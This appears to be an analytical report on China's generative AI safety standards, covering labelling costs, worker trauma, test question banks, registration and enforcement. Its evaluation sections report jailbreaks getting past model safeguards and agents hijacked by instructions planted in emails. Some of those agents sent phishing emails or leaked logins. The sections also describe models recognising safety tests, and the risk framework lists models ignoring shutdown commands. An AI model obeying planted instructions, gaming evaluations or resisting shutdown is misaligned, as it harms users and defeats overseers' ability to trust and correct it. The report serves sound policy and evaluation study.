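Short texts cost far less to label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. For judging which of several answers is better, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price at a dollar or more per human judgement, sometimes above $10, and at less than a cent per model judgement.

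In a dataset the size of Skywork's, with 26 million pairs, a safety share of 3% would be 780,000 items. At 419 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 91,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work for one person. The draft's 30% would have taken about 500 years, which may partly explain why SAMR lowered the figure. These estimates are probably too high, because approving an existing label is probably faster than comparing two long answers. A large company could afford to review the 3%, but it would have good reason to hurry its reviewers.

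A record of approval does not prove that the reviewer read the item. Because the platform must log the time of every action, an assessor could look for reviewers who approve long answers within seconds. This test would be easy and useful, but neither standard includes it.

### Harm to workers

Reviewing every safety item by hand also means people have to read all the material, including descriptions of violence, abuse and suicide. In preference data, the bad answers may be as disturbing as the prompts.

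The best clinical evidence comes from content moderators, who decide what social media sites and search engines should remove. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and studied 45 workers in the United States. In both samples, about 26% of moderators had scores suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% had scores suggesting depression.

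The American sample included data labellers and technical support staff who did not expect to see much graphic material. Moderators were about eight times as likely as this group to have a current mood disorder. This suggests that the danger comes much more from disturbing content and working conditions than from labelling itself. Workers who thought their employer cared little about wellbeing tended to be more depressed. The American sample was small, however. Many moderators also see graphic images and videos all day, so the rates may be lower among people who label text for a chatbot.

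Reports on data workers themselves are less systematic but reach similar findings. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and describes trauma, substance dependence and exploitative contracts. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a survey in which 76 workers reported 60 incidents of psychological harm. Neither report reliably estimates how common such harm is. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) concludes that researchers still struggle to measure it well enough to evaluate workplace improvements. The surveys by Gauthier and Equidem did not cover workers in China.

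Automation may make the remaining human work worse. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as software takes over routine labelling, people spend more of their time on sensitive and disturbing material. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that freelancers who find such tasks online are also less likely than employees to have psychological support.

The rules on annotators in the two Chinese standards cover competence, discipline and data security, but not counselling, warnings before disturbing tasks or limits on daily exposure. Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily limits, a supportive workplace and software features that make intrusive memories less likely. SAMR could add daily limits to the Labelling Specification without weakening the review of safety labels, since organisers could rotate the work among more reviewers.

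### Marking AI-generated content

A separate mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, has governed the marking of AI-generated content, which English translations also call "labelling", since 1 September 2025. SAMR's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) requires both visible or audible marks and hidden ones. A written notice must combine "AI" or its Chinese equivalent with a word for "generated" or "synthesised", though a text can carry a small "AI" superscript or subscript instead. On images and videos, the notice must appear at an edge or corner, in characters whose height is at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. Videos must show it at the start for at least two seconds. Audio needs a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code. The hidden mark, in the file's metadata, records whether AI definitely, possibly or apparently made the content, which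 service produced it and which platform distributed it, with an identification number from each. Companies can optionally embed a digital watermark in the content itself.

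## Testing the finished model

Clean data and careful labels improve a model only indirectly, so the Basic Requirements also requires a test of the model's answers. The provider, or an outside body, puts questions to the model and counts the acceptable answers. The main text gives only the 90% pass rate, which counts answers that show none of the 31 listed risks. Appendix B gives the refusal thresholds and the minimum numbers of questions.

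### The question banks

Before the test, the provider builds three test question banks, which it then updates at least once a month.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Questions drawn | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2; 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers pass in both checks |
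| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Each question bank must cover every language the service supports and every type of content it produces. The provider then draws questions at random, and people judge the model's replies against the provider's own criteria. The software check uses keywords or a classification model instead of people.

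The 90% threshold applies to "model-generated content", which in CSET's translation means the model's direct output, before any other processing. If a service's filter replaces a libellous answer with an apology, the original answer still counts as a failure. This is one of the standard's better rules, because attackers can get around filters, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one.

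A model that just meets the threshold fails on one test question in ten, but it would fail less often in ordinary use because the questions are about the listed risks, which few users ask about. If one in 1,000 messages to a chatbot resembles a test question and the model fails on 10% of those, one message in 10,000 produces a bad answer. A service with 100 million messages a day would then have 10,000 bad answers a day for its filters to catch.

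A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to estimate the overall pass rate. A model with a true pass rate of 88% would pass the check only about 3% of the time, while a model at 92% would pass more than 99% of the time. The test's weaknesses come from the choice of questions and from combining all the results into one rate.

### Questions the model must answer

A model that refused everything would score 100% on the questions it must refuse. It would also do well on the content bank, since a refusal rarely contains any of the risks. But it would fail on the bank of questions it should answer. Nine of that bank's 13 subjects concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

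The standard doesn't explain this choice, but the subjects closely match the risks in A.1 and A.2, where a cautious developer is most likely to refuse too much. The easiest way to avoid a bad answer about the Communist Party is to block every question that mentions it, but that would also block a pupil's question about when it was founded. Because the standard allows at most 15 refusals in 300 questions, the developer has to train the model to distinguish the pupil's question from a call to overthrow the government. The authorities presumably also want Chinese chatbots to explain the country's system and history so that users don't turn to foreign sources.

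This part of the test counts only refusals, and the standard doesn't define "refusal". A false or evasive answer passes as long as the reviewer doesn't class it as a refusal, so a model could pass by answering an awkward question with a paragraph of official rhetoric.

The provider can also avoid the hardest questions. A model must refuse only obviously extreme or harmful questions, so it is hard to tell whether it must refuse one about how many people died in Beijing in June 1989. The provider needs only 20 questions per subject, so it can leave this one out of both banks.

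As an exception for specialised models, the provider of a medical chatbot may leave Chinese history out of the test questions the chatbot should answer, but must then include it among those it should refuse. The chatbot would then fail a harmless question about the Tang dynasty if it answered.

### How a pooled pass rate hides failures

Suppose a content bank has 2,000 questions, of which 20 are about privacy. A random draw of 1,000 will include about 10 of the 20. If the model reveals private information in all 10 answers and passes every other question, its pass rate is still 99%, even though it failed every privacy question in the draw.

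More generally, if a share *w* of the bank concerns a risk and the model fails a share *f* of those questions, that risk lowers the expected pass rate by *w* × *f*. The table applies this formula to a bank of 2,000 questions containing the minimum number of questions on each risk shown, assuming the model passes all the other questions.

| Risks the model always fails | Questions in the bank | Expected pass rate |
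|---|---|---|
| One risk in A.3, A.4 or A.5 | 20 | 99% |
| One risk in A.1 or A.2 | 50 | 97.5% |
| All seven risks in A.4 | 140 | 93% |
| All twelve risks in A.3 and A.4 | 240 | 88% |

A model could therefore disregard other people's health, reputation, privacy and every other interest in A.4 and still pass. A larger question bank can make this worse, because the minimum number of questions for each risk does not grow with the bank. If only 20 of 10,000 questions are about privacy, a draw of 1,000 will include two on average, and none about 12% of the time.

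The refusal test has the same flaw. If 20 of the bank's 500 questions promote terrorism, a model that answers all of them but refuses everything else it should would fail about 12 of 300 test questions. The test allows 15 failures, so the model would pass about 95% of the time. The test also pools languages. Appendix B sets no minimum number of questions per language, so a provider could test a service offered in Chinese and Thai with only a few Thai questions.

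Separate pass rates for each risk would solve this but would require more questions. If a model passes all 10 questions on a risk, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 questions without a failure. For 31 risks, that is 1,829 answers, less than twice the number people already have to check, so the extra work would not be a strong objection.

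### Questions written by the provider

Two providers can meet every minimum with question banks of very different difficulty, so the same model can pass with one bank and fail with the other. Suppose a model fails 2% of plainly worded questions and 60% of questions that disguise a harmful request, for instance as a scene in a novel. If 5% of the questions in the bank are disguised, the pass rate is 100% − (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%) = 95.1%. If 30% are disguised, it falls to 80.6%.

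The main text defines a safety risk test question bank as a set of questions that can cause the target model to produce risky output, which suggests the questions should be difficult. But Appendix B sets minimums only for size, coverage and updating, with no check of difficulty.

Developers can also train on the test questions. The main text suggests using a test question bank to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to find and fix weaknesses, but the provider doesn't have to keep separate questions for the final assessment. A model that has learned good answers to 2,000 known questions may do much worse on new ones. Monthly updates help if they replace much of the bank, but the standard sets no minimum for how much they must replace.

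The choice of tests can greatly affect how a model compares with others. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them unpublished, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to fit the results. The comparison concerns ability rather than safety, but a provider that needs to pass a safety test has at least as much reason to choose favourable questions.

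It makes sense to involve the provider, because it knows what its product does and a general question bank would fit a legal assistant or an image generator poorly. A published national bank would also soon end up in training data. The best arrangement is probably to use the provider's bank during development and have an outside body run the final test with undisclosed questions. That would also make different companies' scores comparable.

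### Checks of records and systems

The rest of the model assessment mostly consists of reading documents.

Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and remove any they find, for example through fine-tuning. The assessor checks for a plan and inspection records but does not search for backdoors. A provider can therefore pass if its detection method is weak and finds nothing. Providers must also check for security flaws in the code and development frameworks they use.

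Once the service is running, the provider monitors inputs for attacks, such as attempts to extract data and injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model processes. The provider also needs a routine for evaluating the model and emergency measures. The assessor checks the documents and logs.

The provider has to repeat its safety assessment in-house after every important update. The standard doesn't define "important", so a company that changes its model often can make many small updates that add up to a large change without ever triggering a new assessment.

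The training environment must be separate from the one that serves users, so that a break-in at the service does not expose training data. Providers can use different servers or separate the two with software, for example by running them in different virtual networks.

### What a pass predicts

If the questions are fair, a pass is good evidence that the model will handle similar, plainly worded questions in the same way until someone changes the model. It is much weaker evidence of how the model will respond to disguised requests or behave as an agent, or of whether its political answers are true.

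Independent evaluators have tested Chinese models on all of these. Their published findings don't include the models' scores on the national test, so readers can't calculate how well either set of results predicts the other. In some cases the evaluators also ran downloaded models on their own servers, without the filters a Chinese service would apply. The results still show what can go wrong in areas the national test's questions don't cover.

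### Disguised requests

Appendix B doesn't require the question banks to include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In September 2025, a month before the Basic Requirements took effect, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

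The press release was openly political, and quoted the US Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but the gap is too wide for small scoring choices to explain.

Later results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from Zhipu, which helped draft TC260-003 and is now called Z.ai outside China. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. They tried each request on its own, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with and without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It was less cautious about biology, answering sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones.

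This comparison favours the American companies' closed models. CAISI tested them with the companies' own filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai's service may use. The test fairly compared what each company released, but it doesn't show which company trained its model better.

Two months later, Anthropic researchers tested the successor, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this conclusion. The results differ from CAISI's, possibly because the model changed or the attacks were stronger. Either way, a model's resistance to one set of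 jailbreaks is weak evidence that it will resist the next.

Tests of open models have a further limit, because anyone who has the files can alter the model to remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse these models. The national test has the same limit, since it measures refusals in the version that the provider trained.

### Models working as agents

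The three banks test how a model answers questions, not how it acts as an agent.

GLM-5.2 never refused during 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software over as many as 300 turns. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards respond to openly malicious wording but do not fully prevent it from helping with an attack when the wording is neutral. Safeguards of this kind would do well on a test made up of obviously harmful questions.

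A joint evaluation by British and American government testers found the same gap in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The testers also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders, so the result does not apply to well-protected companies.

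Agents can also be hijacked by instructions that an attacker plants in an email or document they read while working for a user. In CAISI's 2025 simulations, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or handed over login details. GLM-5.2 did much better. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, although it failed sooner than the closed American models when an automated system kept searching for new attacks. Chinese developers can evidently make their models more resistant to hijacking, but none of the thresholds in Appendix B requires a provider to do so. The closest requirement is to monitor inputs for injection attacks, which an assessor checks by reviewing documents.

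### Political answers

Researchers outside China measure political control by counting refusals and by checking whether answers repeat official claims. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen had "no memory of Tiananmen Square", an example of avoidance.

CAISI concentrates on whether models repeat official claims. Its 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

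For Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, CAISI used a larger set of questions and calculated the average share of the Party's talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to that for R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The 26% and the 12% are not comparable because CAISI changed the questions between the two evaluations.

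The gap between languages may exist because the model's Chinese training text contains more official material, or because Moonshot concentrated its political fine-tuning on Chinese. Appendix B would allow the latter, because it sets no minimum number of questions for each language. CAISI's figures can't separate these causes.

These scores also measure nearly the opposite of what the Chinese test rewards. CAISI marks a model down for giving the official account of a disputed event. A Chinese assessor would probably count the same answer as safe and, if the question came from the bank that models are expected to answer, as properly answered. A model that gives a critical account might do well with CAISI and fail in China for harming the national image. Passing the Chinese test therefore does not show that a model is accurate on these subjects.

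The limit on refusals may even make distortion more common, because the test penalises silence on China's system and history, which gives developers a reason to replace refusals with approved answers. Users can see from a refusal that they need to look elsewhere, but not from a fluent official answer. This side effect is plausible but unconfirmed, since no published experiment has compared the same models before and after the rule took effect.

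### Tests by Chinese organisations

Like American agencies and companies, the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI has found weak safeguards. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from 15 developers in several countries. In the platform's first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, 40% of models scored above 80 on a measure of safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* adds that only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed above 80 in every test. This agrees with CAISI's finding about the leading American models, but other Western developers fell short, so the difference isn't simply between China and the United States.

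The same report used the honesty benchmark MASK, on which only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia regards dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misreport what it can do or has done. The national test has no equivalent measure. Its entries on false and inaccurate content cover mistakes, but not whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

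Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stalled. This could be because developers focus on the harms that tests and regulators examine, although commercial pressure could also produce this pattern.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, also tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says companies register their models for tests in June and July, after which CAICT issues certificates and publicises the results. With an outside tester, providers don't control the questions. But companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register, so the published results probably make the industry look safer than it is.

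### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests depend on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it, which is becoming less certain. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), their awareness of being tested had risen from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

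The national test is probably easy for a model to recognise, since an isolated question about overthrowing the state looks little like an ordinary conversation. Recognising the test does not prove that a model would behave worse outside it, but providers could check. They already monitor users' inputs, so they could take real conversations on the same subjects, remove the personal details, and compare the pass rate of the answers with the pass rate on the question bank.

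## Registration, inspection and penalties

A company could ignore the Basic Requirements without breaking the law, but it would have trouble launching a public chatbot in China because of the Interim Measures of 2023, the binding rules on generative AI. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces them in English. Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this includes providers of ordinary chatbots.

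The Basic Requirements details that assessment. According to its introduction in CSET's translation, it supports registration, testing and evaluation, and regulators and outside assessors can use it as a reference. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches a draft of the standard to the measures article by article, linking the rules on data sources to Article 7, for example, and those on labelling to Article 8. A provider that falls far short of the standard may therefore also be violating a binding duty, although the measures contain none of the standard's percentages.

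### Which services must register

| Service | Procedure |
|---|---|
| A public service based on the provider's own model | Registration with the CAC |
| A public app that directly uses a registered model | A simpler entry with the local CAC office |
| A tool used only inside a company | None under the Interim Measures |

Registration is called *beian* (备案) in Chinese, and the local entry is called *dengji* (登记). Translators often render *beian* as "filing" and *dengji* as "registration", so English-language figures for "registered" services can refer to either.

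The local entry covers apps that call a registered model through a programming interface or another direct way. A travel company that adds a registered chatbot to its app can therefore rely on the model developer's assessment. If it instead fine-tuned an open model and ran the result itself, it would presumably need a full registration, because regulators would not have reviewed the modified model.

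The Interim Measures do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. However, *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that "the public" is interpreted very broadly and that a provider can be anyone who offers a service through a programming interface. A company that sells a model only to other businesses might therefore still have to register. Even purely internal users get some encouragement to choose registered models, because TC260 recommended them in its July 2026 guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents.

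Many providers have to file twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that they file the algorithm with the central CAC under older rules, and the generative AI service with the provincial office under the Interim Measures. An AI product that doesn't generate content, such as a recommendation system, needs only the algorithm filing.

### From assessment to approval

The provider can assess the service itself or hire an outside body. TC260-003, the 2024 forerunner of the Basic Requirements, set out what the report should contain. In AGORA's English text, the assessor must mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and support each result with evidence or an explanation. A provider that has not met a requirement can show that another measure works equally well, or describe its plan to comply later. If the provider does the assessment itself, at least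 three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part.

The provider submits its documents to the provincial office, and the central CAC completes the registration. Regulators also test the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, and reviewing their training data and safety processes. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time and that the reasons were not very clear. The company asked its peers for advice, made changes and passed the second time. The process took months.

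Each registered service has a number that users and app stores can check. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) tells apps already on the market to display the name and number of the model they use. Huawei has added a check of registration and marking to its app store, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). App stores therefore give companies much of their practical reason to register, since an unregistered app can lose access to customers before any regulator penalizes it.

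### How many services have registered

The table combines the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice with earlier totals from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Registered services | Apps with a local entry |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
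| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local entries grew faster and in 2026 outnumbered new registrations for the first time, by 520 to 497. More companies are evidently building on models that someone else has registered.

The CAC registered 133 services in September and October 2026, including three that run on phones and one that imitates a human personality. Regulators could plausibly test that many. The manual part of the standard's model test involves reading at least 1,600 answers, so repeating it for all 133 services would mean reading about 213,000. If the 31 provincial-level offices shared the work equally, each would read fewer than 7,000 in two months. Monitoring 1,245 registered services as their developers update them is a much larger task.

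### Inspections and campaigns

Regulators can inspect a service after launch under Article 19 of the Interim Measures. The provider must cooperate and explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. But most of the enforcement that the CAC publicises comes from campaigns lasting several months, in which local offices and internet platforms look for particular problems.

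The CAC launched a three-month campaign against AI misuse in April 2025. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* lists the use of information that infringes copyright or privacy among the campaign's targets. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports the results of the campaign's first phase, which also dealt with face-swapping, voice imitation and missing marks on AI-generated content.

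A four-month campaign followed in April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the CAC would examine whether large models were registered, how providers reviewed content and whether training datasets were safe. The second phase focused on what people made with AI, including false news, impersonation and violent videos. Xinhua published the CAC's account of that phase in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

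| Campaign phase | AI products, sites or apps | Items removed | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2025 | More than 3,500 | More than 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 |
| First phase, 2026 | More than 14,000 | More than 6 million | More than 26,000 |
| Second phase, 2026 | More than 2,400 | More than 5.6 million | More than 49,000 |

The 14,000 products in the 2026 campaign are more than six times the number of registered services and local entries combined. They include websites and individual AI agents, and many may have been caught for reasons other than registration. But failure to register was one of the campaign's main targets, so many services had probably launched without registering.

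Training data received much less visible attention. The CAC reported the removal of nine open-source datasets in the first phase of the 2026 campaign, without naming them or explaining what was wrong with them. The office in Zhejiang province, where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters, ordered improvements covering the safety of training data and protection against data poisoning. Xinhua adds that DeepSeek introduced anomaly-detection software into its data collection and preprocessing. This suggests that regulators look at training data, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the 5% limit on sources or the pass rates after filtering.

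Marking is easier to enforce because an inspector can see whether a video has a notice. In February 2026, the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unmarked AI content, according to TechNode (2026). OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says the authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts by early May. That total may include the 13,421 accounts announced in February.

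Most of these sanctions fell on people who posted content, but in April 2026 the CAC also acted against AI services. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC had local authorities issue warnings and correction orders to Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI over missing marks. All three belong to ByteDance, so the CAC was evidently willing to publicly sanction one of the country's largest AI companies, though not severely.

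### The laws behind the penalties

The Basic Requirements contains no penalties. A provider commits no offence if its model scores 85% on a recommended test instead of the 90% needed to pass. It can still face penalties for related conduct, such as launching without the required assessment, generating illegal content or misusing personal data.

Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers regulators to existing laws for penalties, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If none of them covers the violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Under Article 20, the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they don't follow the rules.

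The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Mills puts its maximum fine for serious violations at 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. DLA Piper describes the law's new clause on AI as a general commitment by the state to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The clause doesn't turn the standard's thresholds into legal duties. The Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines for misusing personal data, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

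For a large technology company, a fine of 10 million yuan matters less than losing access to users. The CAC's account of the 2026 campaign lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as measures against AI services that refuse to correct violations. It gives no amounts for fines. The emphasis on refusal suggests that a provider usually gets a chance to fix the problem first.

DLA Piper reports that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026, issued in May, calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. The previous year's plans had moved away from a single law. A new law could give parts of the standard direct legal force, but the government has not published a timetable or details.

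### Enforceability after launch

The registration figures give some support to CSET's doubt that the stricter rules can be enforced in such a competitive industry. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a registration change for only one service, although many of the 1,245 registered services must have been updated in that time. Some updates may have appeared as new registrations, and others may not have been changes that providers had to report. Either way, regulators probably leave providers to reassess most updates themselves.

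Some requirements are also easier for an outsider to check than others. A regulator can test answers, look for a missing mark or search for a registration number without the company's help. Checking consent, copyright or the quality of a safety label requires access to the provider's data and a lot of time. Competition therefore gives companies the strongest incentive to skimp on the training-data rules, because doing so saves money with little risk that anyone will notice.

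The CAC lists the services that pass, but not how many fail, their scores or the reasons. In its examples from the second phase of the 2026 campaign, it partly masks account and app names with asterisks. Researchers therefore can't calculate a failure rate, and other companies learn little about what regulators allow.

This leaves regulators considerable discretion over how broadly to read "the public" and how strictly to apply a recommended standard. The Interim Measures don't set out the registration procedure in detail, so a company has few rules to cite if its application stalls. Discretion can also help companies, because a regulator can accept a sensible alternative where the text is impractical, as with consent for web data. But an applicant that knows officials or has registered before will find it easier to guess what regulators want.

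### Costs and compliance

Small companies have fewer people to do this work. The standard's main manual checks for a text model cover about 9,600 items: 4,000 for harmful content, 4,000 for personal information and 1,600 answers. At two minutes each, one person would need 320 hours, or eight weeks, which a start-up could manage. Keeping records for every data source, reviewing every safety label and waiting months for approval are likely to be a greater burden. A company that fails also has to repeat some of the work while its competitors are already selling.

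The local entry spares many small firms most of this expense, but it also makes them dependent on the companies that own registered models. Those companies can raise prices or withdraw access. The rules therefore probably favour large developers, though they don't prevent small firms from offering AI products.

There is good evidence that companies take registration seriously. An employee of a leading Beijing start-up told the Financial Times that security filtering was extremely important because the company's underlying model was very uninhibited. Xinhua describes how Zhipu built a system to review conversations in which a user's intention changes over several turns, and how MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software. Xinhua's account was supplied by the CAC, which has an interest in showing that its campaign worked, so the account is better evidence that companies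 built these systems than that the systems are effective.

Delayed launches are harder to fake. The Hangzhou company spent months getting approval for its model. According to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple registered its Apple Intelligence features for tablets and laptops only in November 2026. That was about two years after their release in the United States. Commercial negotiations and politics may explain part of the wait, but Apple had much to gain from the Chinese market and would hardly have held the features back for so long if it could have launched them without approval.

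## Grading risks by likelihood and severity

Under the Basic Requirements, a chatbot for a small bookshop needs the same 90% pass rate as one with a hundred million users, even though the larger chatbot's failures could do far more damage. TC260 is developing a method that sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and how likely that harm is. The non-binding Governance Framework, now in its third version, classifies the risks and names the factors that make them more or less serious. A draft national standard from July 2026 would sort AI applications into five grades.

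Methods of this kind usually start from expected harm, *R* = *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of a harmful event in a given period and *L* is the loss if it happens. A fault with a 10% chance per year of costing 1 million yuan has the same expected harm, 100,000 yuan a year, as one with a 0.1% chance of costing 100 million. Assessors who lack exact figures put *p* and *L* into bands, such as "rare" and "severe", and read the grade from a table called a risk matrix.

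### The three classes of risk

TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese proposal for international cooperation, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compares the framework's three versions in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a republished television interview. Wen says the first version concentrated on risks inherent in the technology and risks of applying it. Version 2.0, from September 2025, paid more attention to wider effects, such as those on employment and ethics, and added principles for trustworthy AI. It kept the earlier structure but introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

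Version 3.0, from September 2026, has all three classes.

| Class | Source of the harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities | Invented facts, biased decisions, backdoors in software components |
| Application risks | Mistakes, misuse or attacks when people use AI | Agents with too many permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
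| Wider effects, which TC260 calls "derivative" risks | AI's influence on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Disruption of social structures, AI escaping human control |

Loss of control appears in all three classes of risk. TC260 treats a model that ignores a shutdown command as an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own as an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk. The division makes some sense because different people can act on each class. A developer can retrain the model and an operator can restrict the agent's access, but no single company is responsible for the derivative risk. The framework has separate guidelines for those who develop models, deploy applications, run them and use them.

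China Briefing says version 2.0 added loss of control, but AI Safety in China had already described version 1.0 as the country's first such framework to cover frontier risks substantially. Version 2.0 therefore probably expanded an existing concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls version 2.0 a comprehensive account of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

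### Agents, robots and models that evade tests

The most visible change in version 3.0 is that agents and robots have their own categories. Wen explains that online rules used to deal mainly with behaviour and information that people had brought from the physical world into a virtual one. Agents reverse that direction, because what they do on a computer can have physical consequences.

| System | Risk | What can go wrong |
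|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials or excessive permissions give it access to tools and files it should not use |
| Agent | Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands the user, drifts from the task or adopts an attacker's goal |
| Agent | Use of tools | A tampered tool or plug-in feeds it false data |
| Agent | Memory | False memories lead to bad decisions, or an attacker steals what it has stored |
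| Robot | Perception | A blocked view, a sudden change of light or a false signal misleads its sensors |
| Robot | Physical action | A wrong decision or faulty part injures someone or stops a production line |
| Robot | Contact with people | Users become emotionally dependent on it, or nobody can establish who is responsible for an accident |
| Robot | Work in groups | One faulty or malicious machine causes failures in the others |

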